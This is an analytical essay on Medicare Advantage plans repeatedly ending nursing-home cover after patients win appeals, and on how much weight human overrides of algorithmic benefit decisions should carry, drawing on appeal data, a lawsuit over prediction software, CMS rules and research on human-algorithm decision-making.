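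Acentra Health handles these appeals in 29 states. In *Unlocking Insights*, its chief medical officer, Whitley (2024), describes how its reviewers decide. They check the clinical notes for a need for daily skilled nursing. They compare the patient's mobility at the time of the appeal with her mobility before her illness or injury and on admission, and with her therapist's goals. They also look at her latest treatment and at whether the facility has planned how to maintain her condition or trained someone to care for her. They typically side with a patient who can walk only a much shorter distance than she could before she fell ill.

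None of these steps involves an earlier appeal. The doctor who reviews a second notice decides whether the patient needs daily skilled care now, much as an assessor might decide Irene's case from scratch.

A spokesperson for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told KFF Health News that a patient who wins an appeal keeps her cover only until the plan or the facility decides she no longer needs the care. The ruling cancels one end date but doesn't protect her cover for any set period, so the plan can decide the same question again almost at once.

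Losing an appeal also costs the plan little, because it pays only for care it already owed. The patient has to assemble her evidence again for each appeal, and she loses her cover if any one of them fails.

### Patricia Maynard's appeals

Patricia Maynard, an 80-year-old retired school cafeteria worker in Connecticut, was recovering from a hip replacement in a nursing home in December 2021. UnitedHealthcare told her it was ending her cover. Her doctors disagreed, and she was in too much pain to walk. Staying without insurance would have cost about $415 a day.

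She appealed, and the company reversed its decision. A few days later she received another notice, again over her medical team's objections. Her lawyer said the cycle repeated ten more times.

UnitedHealthcare would not explain to KFF Health News why it had limited her cover. It said that it bases such decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's medical records, and that members who disagree can appeal. CMS called her repeated appeals part of the usual process. Without knowing what the plan thought had changed between notices, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the later ones had a new reason.

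Other patients give up appealing. In *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, Lipschutz describes "Mrs. S", an 82-year-old with multiple sclerosis who entered a nursing facility with a broken leg. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks of therapy. The first termination notice came after seven days, when she still needed round-the-clock care and a hoist to get out of bed. Over the next six weeks she appealed against that notice and five more, spending about 20 hours a week on calls and paperwork. She developed serious pressure wounds. After the last denial she went home, her wounds worsened, and surgeons amputated her leg.

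Lipschutz works for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents such patients, and the account doesn't establish that the notices caused the amputation. But it does show how an override can lapse because the patient stops appealing, without any reviewer finding that she has recovered.

### How often plans repeat their notices

Acentra has published several counts of repeat notices, meaning further notices to the same patient during the same stay. These counts do not all measure the same thing.

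| Period | What Acentra counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2024 | Medicare Advantage appeals that resulted from a repeat notice | 24%, against 10% in traditional Medicare |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | The same | 26%, against 10% in traditional Medicare |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | Medicare Advantage notices that were repeats | 27% |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | Repeat appeals in which reviewers disagreed with the plan | 77% |

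The first two rows come from two issues of Acentra Health's newsletter, *Case Review Connections* (2024 and 2025). Acentra presented the full-year figures at a webinar in January 2026, and Lipschutz quotes them from a report in McKnight's Long-Term Care News.

According to the same report, the 27% equates to an average of 2.7 repeats per patient. That average can't include every patient, because out of every 100 notices, 73 would be first notices and only 27 would be repeats. If it covers only patients who had repeats, ten patients would account for all 27. On this reading, about one patient in seven received a repeat notice, and those who did usually received several. One patient received 12 notices. *News to Note* (2026), a newsletter for doctors who advise hospitals, infers that this patient must have won 11 appeals.

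Reviewers sided with patients much more often on repeat notices than on first ones. In the first quarter of Acentra's data, they disagreed with 42% of Medicare Advantage notices at the initial review, compared with 77% of repeats over the full year. Part of this gap is expected because most people who reach a second appeal have already persuaded one reviewer that they need care. But if plans usually waited until a patient had recovered before issuing another notice, reviewers should have agreed with the plans more often.

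Acentra also found that patients were less mobile when they received a repeat notice than notice recipients were in general. This makes rapid recovery a less likely explanation for most of the repeats. It doesn't prove that individual patients deteriorated between notices, since the people who win appeals tend to be those who can move least.

The reviewers decided whether each patient still needed care, not whether anything had changed since the last appeal. A patient can improve a good deal and still need daily therapy, so the 77% does not measure how many lapses were unjustified. The figures' value as evidence of override decay also depends on who appeals.

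The repeat figures do not separate notices prompted by software from notices that began with a nurse or doctor at the plan. The comparison with traditional Medicare, where one appeal in ten also involved a repeat, does not separate them either, because private plans differ from the traditional programme in who decides and how they are paid, as well as in the software they use.

Better-known figures concern an earlier decision, whether to admit the patient to a nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 19 Medicare Advantage companies. In June 2024 these companies refused 12% of requests for admission. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the companies reversed 95% of those they reconsidered.

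These were first denials rather than repeats, and the companies reversed them themselves. Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' association, objected that the inspector general gave no reasons for the denials, and that companies often reverse a denial because a provider has sent in missing information. In that case, the reversal may rest on evidence that the first decision-maker never saw. The objection is weaker for repeat notices, because the patient is already in the facility and a reviewer has already examined her records.

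### Predictions of how long a patient will stay

The inspector general also found that one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the admission requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for companies that handled requests themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, the companies reversed 97% of them. UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of Maynard's insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024.

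NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, uses millions of medical records to compare a patient with others of similar age, diagnosis and health, and estimates what care the patient will need and for how long. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, patients and care providers in several states said that the insurer often stopped paying on the predicted discharge date. Another insurer wanted to end cover for Ken Drost, an 87-year-old in Wisconsin, after 16 days, exactly as long as naviHealth had predicted he would need, although he still needed help to get out of bed.

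A prediction like this could also produce repeat notices. Walter Dunne, an invented patient, is 84 and has broken his hip. The software predicts that he will need 18 days of nursing-home care. On day 16 his plan sends a notice that his cover will end on day 18, and he appeals. He can walk only three metres, with two people helping, so the reviewer finds that he still needs daily therapy and restores his cover.

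If nobody changes the prediction after the appeal, it stays at 18 days. Walter is then two days over on day 20 and seven days over on day 25. A case manager who compares his stay with the prediction would have more reason each day to send a notice, even if Walter has not improved. To prevent this, the reviewer's ruling would have to change the prediction or stop staff from relying on it.

Nobody has shown publicly that automated systems cause these repeated terminations. Whitley said at the January webinar that plans often repeated their denials at regular intervals, such as weekly. Acentra Health's *Webinar Questions and Answers* (2026) lists reliance on timelines instead of individual clinical review as one reason for repeated appeals. A weekly notice could come from software or from a reminder in a case manager's calendar. Acentra also blames facilities that don't update patients' goals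 or clearly document why patients still need daily care.

A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns naviHealth, said the software "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealthcare says that medical directors or other clinical staff make every final decision to deny or shorten cover.

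Even so, staff who make the formal decision may feel bound by the estimate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that internal documents showed managers setting a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For Walter's 18 days, 1% is about four hours. A case manager with that target would have little room to act on a successful appeal.

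A proposed class action in Minnesota may eventually show how staff used the predictions. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of members' insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). They filed the suit in November 2023, and in February 2025 a judge let some of their claims go ahead. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, wholly or partly granting six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

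The court later gave the plaintiffs until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence on whether the case should proceed as a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over the company's defences, and the plaintiffs complained in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company could have raised a new one months earlier. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The most useful documents on repeat notices would show what happened to a patient's predicted discharge date after she won an appeal.

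### Why plans need to review patients often

People who enter a nursing facility after a fall or an operation are expected to recover, sometimes quickly. Walter might walk three metres on day 18 and climb his front steps on day 24. If his plan had to treat the first finding as settled for months, as a disability agency might, it would pay for care he no longer needed and keep him in a facility when he could be at home. Reviewers agreed with the plan in 23% of repeat appeals, so some second notices were right.

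Nursing homes also have a financial interest in longer stays. Charlene Harrington, an expert on nursing-home payment at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that length of stay and occupancy are the main predictors of a facility's profit. She thinks people are probably better off at home if they are well enough and have support and secure housing. *News to Note* points out that facilities most often discharge patients in traditional Medicare on day 20, when full cover ends and daily charges to the patient begin, which suggests that money affects those decisions too.

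In the quarter to January 2025, Acentra reported that stays averaged 39 days in traditional Medicare and 26 days in Medicare Advantage. These averages don't measure how much care patients needed. The longer stays in traditional Medicare are not necessarily the right length, because facilities gain when patients stay, just as plans gain when they leave early.

These are good reasons for a plan to check on Walter every few days, but not to send a new notice each time. The plan can read his therapy notes on day 20, see that he still walks three metres with two people helping, and continue his cover.

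### The 2024 and 2025 rules

Before Acentra counted these cases, CMS's proposed rules for 2024 described complaints that plans sent another notice a day or two after a successful appeal. The final rule says that a plan's approval for a course of treatment must remain valid "for as long as medically necessary", taking account of the patient's medical history and the treating provider's recommendation.

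This doesn't settle much in Walter's case, because he and his plan disagree about whether his care is still medically necessary. The plan can send him a second notice and say it is following the rule. The rule sets a standard for how long approval should last, but not for what the plan must show after a reviewer has ruled against it.

Lipschutz argues from Acentra's findings that the rule has not stopped improper terminations. Repeats were common after it took effect, but Acentra's published counts start in May 2024, so they can't show whether repeats were more common before the rule.

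Under a separate part of the 2024 rules, a plan that uses an algorithm must base its decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. This requirement might stop a plan from ending Walter's cover solely because of a prediction based on other people, but it doesn't require the plan to treat his successful appeal as one of those circumstances.

The 2025 change comes closer to a departure rule. When a patient appeals, the plan must send her a Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage. If she has already won an appeal during the same stay, the explanation must now identify the specific change in her condition since then that justifies ending her cover. "She can now walk 40 metres with a frame and climb her front steps" would meet this requirement, but "She has passed her expected length of stay" would not, because it doesn't describe a change in her condition.

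Some real changes in a patient's condition do not justify ending coverage. A plan might say that Walter has stopped improving, but Medicare also covers skilled care that maintains a patient's condition or slows its decline, so the plan would have to explain why he no longer needs a nurse or therapist for that. The instruction resembles the medical improvement standard for disability benefits, but it governs what the plan must write and doesn't specify what the reviewer must do if the plan leaves the section blank.

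It also comes late, because the patient receives the detailed explanation only if she appeals, as LeadingAge, an association of care providers, points out. Someone as tired as Mrs. S, who leaves after another notice, never learns whether the plan had identified a change. Moving the requirement to the first page of the repeat notice would help her decide whether to appeal, and would make the plan look for a change before sending the notice.

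LeadingAge's members have seen patients appeal as many as nine times, and the association said the new section could slow the repeats. Lipschutz takes Acentra's figures as a sign that plans are not giving it enough attention. The instruction took effect in January 2025, but plans had until 1 April to start using the revised form. Acentra's 12-month review ended that month, so 11 of its months came before the deadline, which makes his reading hard to judge. A fair test would compare those months with the year that followed.

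Lipschutz wants the requirement written into regulation, with escalating penalties for plans that ignore it. That seems sensible, especially because a plan currently risks little by trying to end cover again. CMS could also require the reviewer to reject a repeat notice that describes no change, without asking the patient for more evidence.

Two other changes in 2025 help patients who have trouble keeping up with a series of appeals. The independent reviewer can now hear late appeals, which previously went back to the plan that had ended the cover. Patients can also now challenge the end of their cover after leaving the facility. Neither change prevents the plan from issuing another termination notice.

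### A minimum gap between notices

CMS also asked in its 2024 proposal whether patients should get more than two days before a plan could end their cover again after a successful appeal, but it did not adopt any change. The Center for Medicare Advocacy had suggested that plans should have to wait at least 14 days before sending another notice and prove a significant change in the patient's condition or needs.

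Suppose Walter wins on day 18, the plan sends a new notice two days after every win, and the reviewer takes two days to decide each appeal. He would receive notices on days 20, 24 and 28. If the plan had to wait 14 days after a win before sending another notice, the next one could not arrive before day 32, so he would avoid three appeals while he was learning to walk again.

If he recovers by day 24, a plan not bound by the gap could send a notice that day and stop paying on day 26. The gap would extend payment until day 34 unless he chose to go home sooner. The eight extra days would cost $3,320 at the $415 daily rate that an uninsured resident of Maynard's nursing home would have paid, although a plan may pay a different rate.

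Fourteen days is also long compared with the average Medicare Advantage stay of 26 days. But a gap, unlike the 2025 instruction, works even if nobody reads the earlier ruling. Software can enforce the gap by blocking notices until a certain date, but it cannot easily determine whether a plan's description of Walter's walking amounts to a real change.

A fixed gap is the same for someone who needs three more days of wound care and someone who needs six more weeks of therapy. The reviewer, who has just read the records, could instead set the date for each patient. If Walter's therapist expects him to manage his front steps in three weeks, the reviewer could protect his cover until then. If the records give no clear date, the default could be 14 days.

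The plan would still need a way to act sooner if Walter recovered faster than expected. It could send the reviewer a new therapy assessment that records a specific improvement, ask for an earlier date, and keep paying until the reviewer answered. The plan would then have to start the process and supply the evidence, and Walter would not need to file another appeal to keep the cover he had won.

Lipschutz would go further and require plans to give some deference to the clinicians treating the patient. Some providers want certain doctors' treatment plans to count as medically necessary unless the insurer proves otherwise. This would give weight to people who have examined Walter, which the plan's medical director usually has not, but also to staff whose employer earns more the longer he stays. The independent reviewer should therefore still be able to overrule them.

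## How much weight a past override should carry

Walter's successful appeal is strong evidence the next morning that he needs daily therapy, but much weaker evidence three weeks later. When a system makes another decision about him, it has to combine the old ruling with any newer information.

Irene's agency could give her appeal far too little weight by adding it to the scoring model as one more input. Her estimated chance of no longer qualifying would then fall only from 0.82 to 0.76, and the agency would still refuse her. If appeal officers are right in nine out of ten cases like hers, the estimate should fall to about 0.10.

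### A simple model of an ageing override

The following model is only an illustration. Let *p* be the probability that the override was right, meaning the person qualified on the day of the ruling. Let *h* be the chance that someone who qualifies stops qualifying within a month. After *t* months, the probability that the person still qualifies is *p*(1 − *h*)^*t*.

If *p* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.02, the probability is still about 0.90 after a week and falls to 0.71 after a year. The fall reflects changes in people's lives, such as new jobs and recoveries, not doubts about the officer.

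Suppose the model then gives her a new adverse score. It gives such scores to 60% of people who do not qualify and 20% of people who do, so the score is three times as likely if she does not qualify. A probability of 0.90 means odds of about 9 to 1 that she qualifies, and the new score divides those odds by three, to about 3 to 1.

| Time since the override | Override alone | Override plus a new adverse score |
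|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| One year | 0.71 | 0.44 |

She probably still qualifies despite the score a week after the ruling, but a year later the same score makes it slightly more likely that she does not.

The right value of *h* varies widely between cases. If 4% of patients in Walter's position recover each day, the probability that he still needs care is 0.68 a week after his appeal and 0.51 after two weeks. For Irene's wages, *h* is close to zero, because the warehouse worker's earnings will not become hers.

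This is another reason to store the narrow finding about the wages as well as the conclusion that she qualifies. Otherwise the agency will gradually give less weight to a finding that is still as sound as when it was made.

The formula assumes a constant rate of change, although recoveries may cluster after an operation, and it ignores people who stop qualifying and later qualify again.

### Why a repeated score is not new evidence

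The drop to 0.74 assumes that the new score contains information the officer did not have. If the agency reruns the same model on the same data a week later, Irene will score 0.82 again whether or not she qualifies. A result that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged, so the probability stays near 0.90.

When a system counts each rerun as fresh evidence, the reruns can quickly outweigh a correct ruling. If the system scores her weekly and divides the odds by three each time, the probability falls to 0.74, 0.48, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 over five weeks, even though nothing about her has changed and the agency has learned nothing since the appeal.

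Even the first score should not count again, because the appeal officer had seen it when ruling in her favour and the 0.9 already reflects it.

The same typing error is harder to recognize a year later because the wage entries it produces have new dates. Those entries would appear in the feed whether or not the person qualified, so they aren't evidence either way.

In many cases only some inputs have changed, so whatever misled the model the first time may still be misleading it. Suppose the model gives another adverse score to 80% of people with past overrides who still qualify and 90% of those who no longer do. An adverse score is then only about 1.1 times as likely for someone who no longer qualifies as for someone who still does. It lowers the probability that the person still qualifies after a year from 0.71 to 0.68, not to 0.44. The agency therefore needs to measure the model's accuracy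 on people who have won overrides, because the model could be much more accurate on claimants in general.

A quick check for an individual case is to score the person again without the rejected evidence. If Irene's score falls to 0.15 when the software leaves out the warehouse wages, the refusal depends on evidence that an officer has already dismissed. If her score stays above 0.70, something else is causing the refusal, and someone should find out what.

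Using a different model does not guarantee independent evidence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found that college admissions models can disagree substantially about the same applicant. A changed score may therefore reflect a developer's choices rather than a change in the person. Two models may also agree because they learned from the same faulty records.

A caseworker can make a similar mistake if she reads Irene's file, sees a score calculated from it, and feels that two independent sources agree. Researchers call this "signal dependence neglect", and a study of 227 radiologists set out to measure it, according to the summary site Empirical Economics of AI.

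### Setting the threshold from the costs of mistakes

As with a banned image, what the agency should do at a probability of 0.44 also depends on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes, refusing someone who qualifies and paying someone who does not. *Man and machine* makes the same point about risk scores in court, where choosing a threshold is a question of values that cannot be settled with data.

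Let *q* be the probability that the person still qualifies, *R* the harm of a wrongful refusal and *C* the harm of a wrongful payment. If the agency must either refuse or continue the benefit, it should refuse when *q* is below *C* ÷ (*C* + *R*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.50, so a probability of 0.44 leads to refusal. If a wrongful refusal is four times as harmful as a wrongful payment, the threshold falls to 0.20 and the benefit continues.

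An existing threshold implies a relative weight for these harms, even if nobody discussed it. Irene's agency refuses anyone whose estimated chance of no longer qualifying is above 0.70, meaning *q* is below 0.30. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the agency is treating a wrongful refusal as about 2.3 times as harmful as a wrongful payment. That ratio seems low for someone who may lose her home without the benefit.

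The agency can also ask a person to review the case. Suppose a wrongful payment costs 1 unit, a wrongful refusal costs 4 and a review costs 0.3. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs are as follows.

| Probability that she qualifies | Continue | Refuse | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 0.30 | Continue |
| 0.71 | 0.29 | 2.8 | 0.30 | Continue, narrowly |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.30 | Review |
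| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.30 | Refuse |

Review costs least when the probability is between 0.075 and 0.70. If no new evidence arrives, Irene's probability falls to 0.70 after about 12 months, so these costs would justify a yearly review. The system that counted weekly reruns would send her to a reviewer in the second week for no reason. If nobody had looked at her case by the fifth week, that system would refuse her automatically.

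Reviewers make mistakes, which makes review less attractive. If they are wrong 10% of the time in both directions, review is the cheapest option only between about 0.11 and 0.46. The claimant at 0.44 is barely inside that range. An agency with poor reviewers may do better to leave a benefit in place than to keep checking it.

These figures also assume that payments continue during the review, because stopping them would cause much of the harm of a refusal.

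### Matching the method to the reason

For each override, the agency could choose one of four methods that are simpler than calculating a probability, depending on why the officer ruled as they did.

| Method | Effect on the override | Suitable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Full force until a set date, then none | She cannot attend an assessment until she leaves hospital in March |
| Gradual discounting | Loses weight every month | Her income was below the limit |
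| Departure rule | Full force until someone shows a relevant change or error | She cannot walk 50 metres |
| Permanent correction | No expiry, though new evidence can still show that it was wrong | The warehouse wages belong to someone else |

A fixed expiry date is easy to program and easy for claimants to understand. It works when the reason for the override has a natural end. If an officer picks an arbitrary date for a lasting condition, the old evidence counts in full again once the override expires, and Irene can lose her benefit just because the date has passed.

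Gradual discounting avoids that sudden drop, but it can end a benefit without any new evidence. With the invented rates above, the probability falls below 0.50 after about 29 months. If the agency weighed both mistakes equally and never used reviewers, it would then refuse her only because time had passed. The rate is also based on other people's cases, so someone with a permanent injury would lose protection because claimants with milder injuries tend to recover, much as Walter could lose cover because of a prediction based on other patients.

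A departure rule, such as the medical improvement standard for American disability benefits, prevents this by requiring evidence about the individual. But it doesn't account for the age of the override. At a monthly rate of 2%, only about 8% of people with a ten-year-old override would still qualify, and under a departure rule all the others would keep receiving benefits until somebody examined their cases.

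An agency can combine the two methods, using discounting to decide when to review a case again and the departure rule to decide what the reviewer must find before ending the benefit. In Irene's case, it could schedule a review once the probability falls to 0.70 and continue her benefit unless the reviewer finds that her walking has improved.

A permanent correction suits the wages, but it does the most damage if the officer was wrong. If the employer later writes that its first letter was mistaken and Irene did work in the warehouse, the agency must be able to reopen the finding.

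### How often people are right to overrule a system

All these calculations depend on *p*. The share of appeals that succeed cannot be used as *p*, because it measures how often reviewers disagree with the system, whether or not they are right.

The best evidence is mostly about staff who override a recommendation before it takes effect, which is slightly different from overturning a decision on appeal. An appeal officer usually has more time and may have documents that nobody had seen before. These studies are therefore useful for understanding what makes overrides reliable, but their numbers can't be assumed to hold for appeals.

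Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is an encouraging example. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The software marks the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to decline one. A technical fault gave the software incorrect information, such as zeros in place of real counts, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

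De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers could recognise the software's mistakes. They analysed 11,802 referrals, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate. Workers overrode the software, declining to investigate, in 34% of all the cases it marked as mandatory and in 43% of those it had marked by mistake.

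Workers did better when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with an underestimated score and around 30% of the others. Their judgment seems to have been sound, since the agency later provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

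The workers still investigated most of the cases with mistaken flags. A "mistaken" score in this study is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, which doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong about the child. Workers could also notice the fault by listening to the original call and looking up the correct records. They had learned to make these decisions before the software existed, and newer staff might rely on it more.

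### Why most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

The evidence from bail decisions is much bleaker. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, based on the risk that they would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

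Simply comparing results would be misleading, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. A lenient judge will also see more missed court dates than a strict one, even if both judge risk equally well. Because the court assigned cases almost at random, the researchers could use the records of judges who released almost everyone at a given risk level to estimate how the other judges' detained defendants would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

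On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The study compares judges' overall results, so it does not show that 90% of overrides were wrong. A judge with a poor record can still be right about a particular defendant. An agency also could not easily use such data to give each reviewer a personal *p*, because even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the individual estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which judges were good.

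The better judges seem to have relied more on relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker ones gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Irene's appeal officer had a letter from the employer admitting the mistake, which is much better grounds for overruling a score.

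### What newer studies add

A field experiment in Colorado supports the idea that people do best when they know something the software does not. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly varied whether child-protection teams could see a risk score for each of 4,681 children. The score drew mainly on the family's history and did not include the new allegation. Teams could ignore the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate more high-scoring children. Even so, children whose teams could see the scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

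The discussion notes suggest that the score helped workers focus on what had changed in the family. Simulations also suggest that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, though the experiment had no algorithm-only group.

Similarly, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information did.

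In lending, the value of human changes varies widely from case to case. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved after seeing an AI recommendation. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each on the officers' terms, compared with an estimated 12,109 on the AI's. But the officers' terms reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. Officers added more value when they had learned about a borrower's prospects or family support, and less when they shared a hometown with the borrower, were behind on approval targets or were likely to be tired.

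The estimate for the AI assumes that borrowers would have defaulted at the same rate under its terms, so the average gain is less certain than the differences between officers' decisions. In mid-2024, the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans. After that, personal ties and targets did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm.

Tian Lu's loan experiment, which he describes in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), tested whether showing evaluators the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation helps. Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their overrides became more selective and more effective. The gains came from a few cases where the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

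People can also reject good advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on detecting lies, people advised by a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. People don't reliably catch the worst errors either. In a study summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), people checking a system's recommendations were less likely to adjust those with larger errors, and tended to make smaller adjustments when they did.

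Elsewhere, human involvement seems to have made little difference to quality. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not make the advice worse. *Man and machine* reviews the first randomised trial of risk scores in court, in which a single judge decided some cases with the score and others without it. The judge followed the recommendations in 70% of the cases with a score, but error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly between the two sets of cases.

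An override can also change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores were near a cut-off between supervision levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the score suggested in 15% of cases and lighter supervision in 11%. The stricter overrides reduced new arrests, while the lighter ones had no significant effect. But closer supervision might prevent crime even among people the algorithm had assessed correctly, so the result does not show that officers judged risk better.

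The studies suggest that how far an agency trusts an override should depend on what the reviewer knew. An override based on a new document should get a high *p*. If the officer read the same file as the system and came to a different view, *p* should probably be lower. The agency can estimate both values by having other officers decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the first result. Where a document later settles the facts, the agency can also check which decision was right.

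### When overrides are unreliable or biased

A less reliable override should carry less weight, but it does not become worthless.

| Probability that the override was right | After a year | After a year, with a new adverse score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

If the earlier costs apply and reviewers are accurate, all four cases in the last column should go to a human reviewer rather than be refused automatically. Even at 0.60, refusing someone who might qualify costs more than checking.

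The table also shows that better reviewing has a limited effect. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.98 increases the probability after a year by only 0.06, because by then most of the uncertainty is about what has happened since the override.

Reviewers' decisions can also depend on factors unrelated to the case. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain someone just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct. In Kentucky, Albright (2023) found that recommending lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations.

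Officers' bias affects people who never won an override as well as those who did. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups appeal, 60 in each group qualify, and officers are generous to one group and strict with the other.

| | Favoured group | Disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who win | 57 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Unqualified people who win | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 78% | 95% |

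Overrides in the disfavoured group are more reliable, because officers grant them only in the clearest cases. If the agency uses the overall figure of 85% for everyone, it will give these overrides too little weight and the favoured group's too much. Eighteen qualified people in the disfavoured group have no override, compared with three in the favoured group. Making overrides last would extend that gap into every later review.

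Setting a different *p* for each group would be a poor solution because it would make people's benefits depend on their group and do nothing for the 18 people who wrongly lost. The agency should recheck samples of both failed and successful appeals, and reopen similar cases if it finds a pattern.

### When two overrides conflict

Suppose one officer finds that Irene cannot walk 50 metres, and another finds a month later that she can. If the second officer relied on an examination done after Irene had an operation, the rulings do not conflict, because she may have been unable to walk that far in March and able to in April. The later ruling should therefore govern.

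When two officers read the same surgeon's report and disagree about whether an applicant qualifies, the second ruling deserves no extra weight for being later. Suppose the evidence left the odds even before either officer ruled, and each officer is right 90% of the time. The first officer's ruling that she qualifies raises the probability that she does to 0.90, and the second officer's ruling against her returns it to 0.50. If reviewers are reasonably accurate, that uncertainty justifies another review, but a system that simply applies the latest ruling would refuse her.

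Two rulings in her favour would raise the probability to 0.99, but only if the officers' mistakes were independent. An error in the report could mislead both officers. The second officer may also have agreed mainly because the first decision was in the file. A second ruling based on the same evidence adds much less, as does rerunning the model on it.

The agency could ask a third officer to decide without seeing either result, and pay for a new walking test if the report is ambiguous. The test would probably be more useful than another opinion on the old report. Her benefit should continue until the test result arrives.

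## Keeping overrides when the model is updated

Suppose Irene's agency replaces version 4.1 of its scoring model with version 5.0 before her second review. Her employer is still filing the warehouse wages under her number. The agency could try to carry her override into the new version in three ways.

| Design | Before the review | At the review |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on overrides | Developers change her label in the training data from "no longer qualifies" to "qualifies", then train version 5.0 | Version 5.0 scores her, and the agency acts on the score |
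| Separate store | The officer's ruling goes into a database outside the model | Software finds the ruling and applies it before the agency acts on any score |
| Direct edit | Developers adjust a few numbers inside the model until it gives the right answer about her | The edited model answers, and nothing else checks it |

### One corrected label among hundreds

The scoring model uses Irene's wages, age and medical codes, but not her name. Suppose 500 past claimants had inputs much like hers, and the training data label 410 of them, including Irene, as no longer qualifying. Version 5.0 will score such people at about 0.82. If the developers correct Irene's label, 409 such labels remain and the score falls to 0.818. They would have to correct 60 labels to bring it down to the threshold of 0.70.

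They could count Irene's case more than once. Pushing the score below 0.70 would take 86 copies, but the other 499 people would get the same score. The agency would then keep paying people like them, four in five of whom no longer qualify.

The corrected label is also a false example for the model. It implies that people with steady warehouse wages qualify, when the officer found only that the wages weren't Irene's. The developers should therefore remove the wages from her training record too. But the record then describes a woman with no wages, so training on it won't help her when the wrong wages reappear.

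Retraining works better when many overrides have the same cause. If officers reverse 60 of those 410 refusals because the model handles one kind of medical report badly, a version trained on their rulings may stop making that mistake for everyone. But wrongful refusals that were never appealed stay in the training data as correct decisions, so the new version may still learn part of the error.

### A personal adjustment to the score

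Developers could instead adjust the model's score for each claimant, based on past rulings about that person. The adjustment moves the score a fraction *n*/(*n* + *k*) of the way toward the average of those rulings. Here *n* is the number of rulings, and *k* is how much rulings about one person vary around the truth, divided by how much people with the same inputs truly differ from each other. Insurers use the same formula to decide how far one customer's claims should change that customer's premium.

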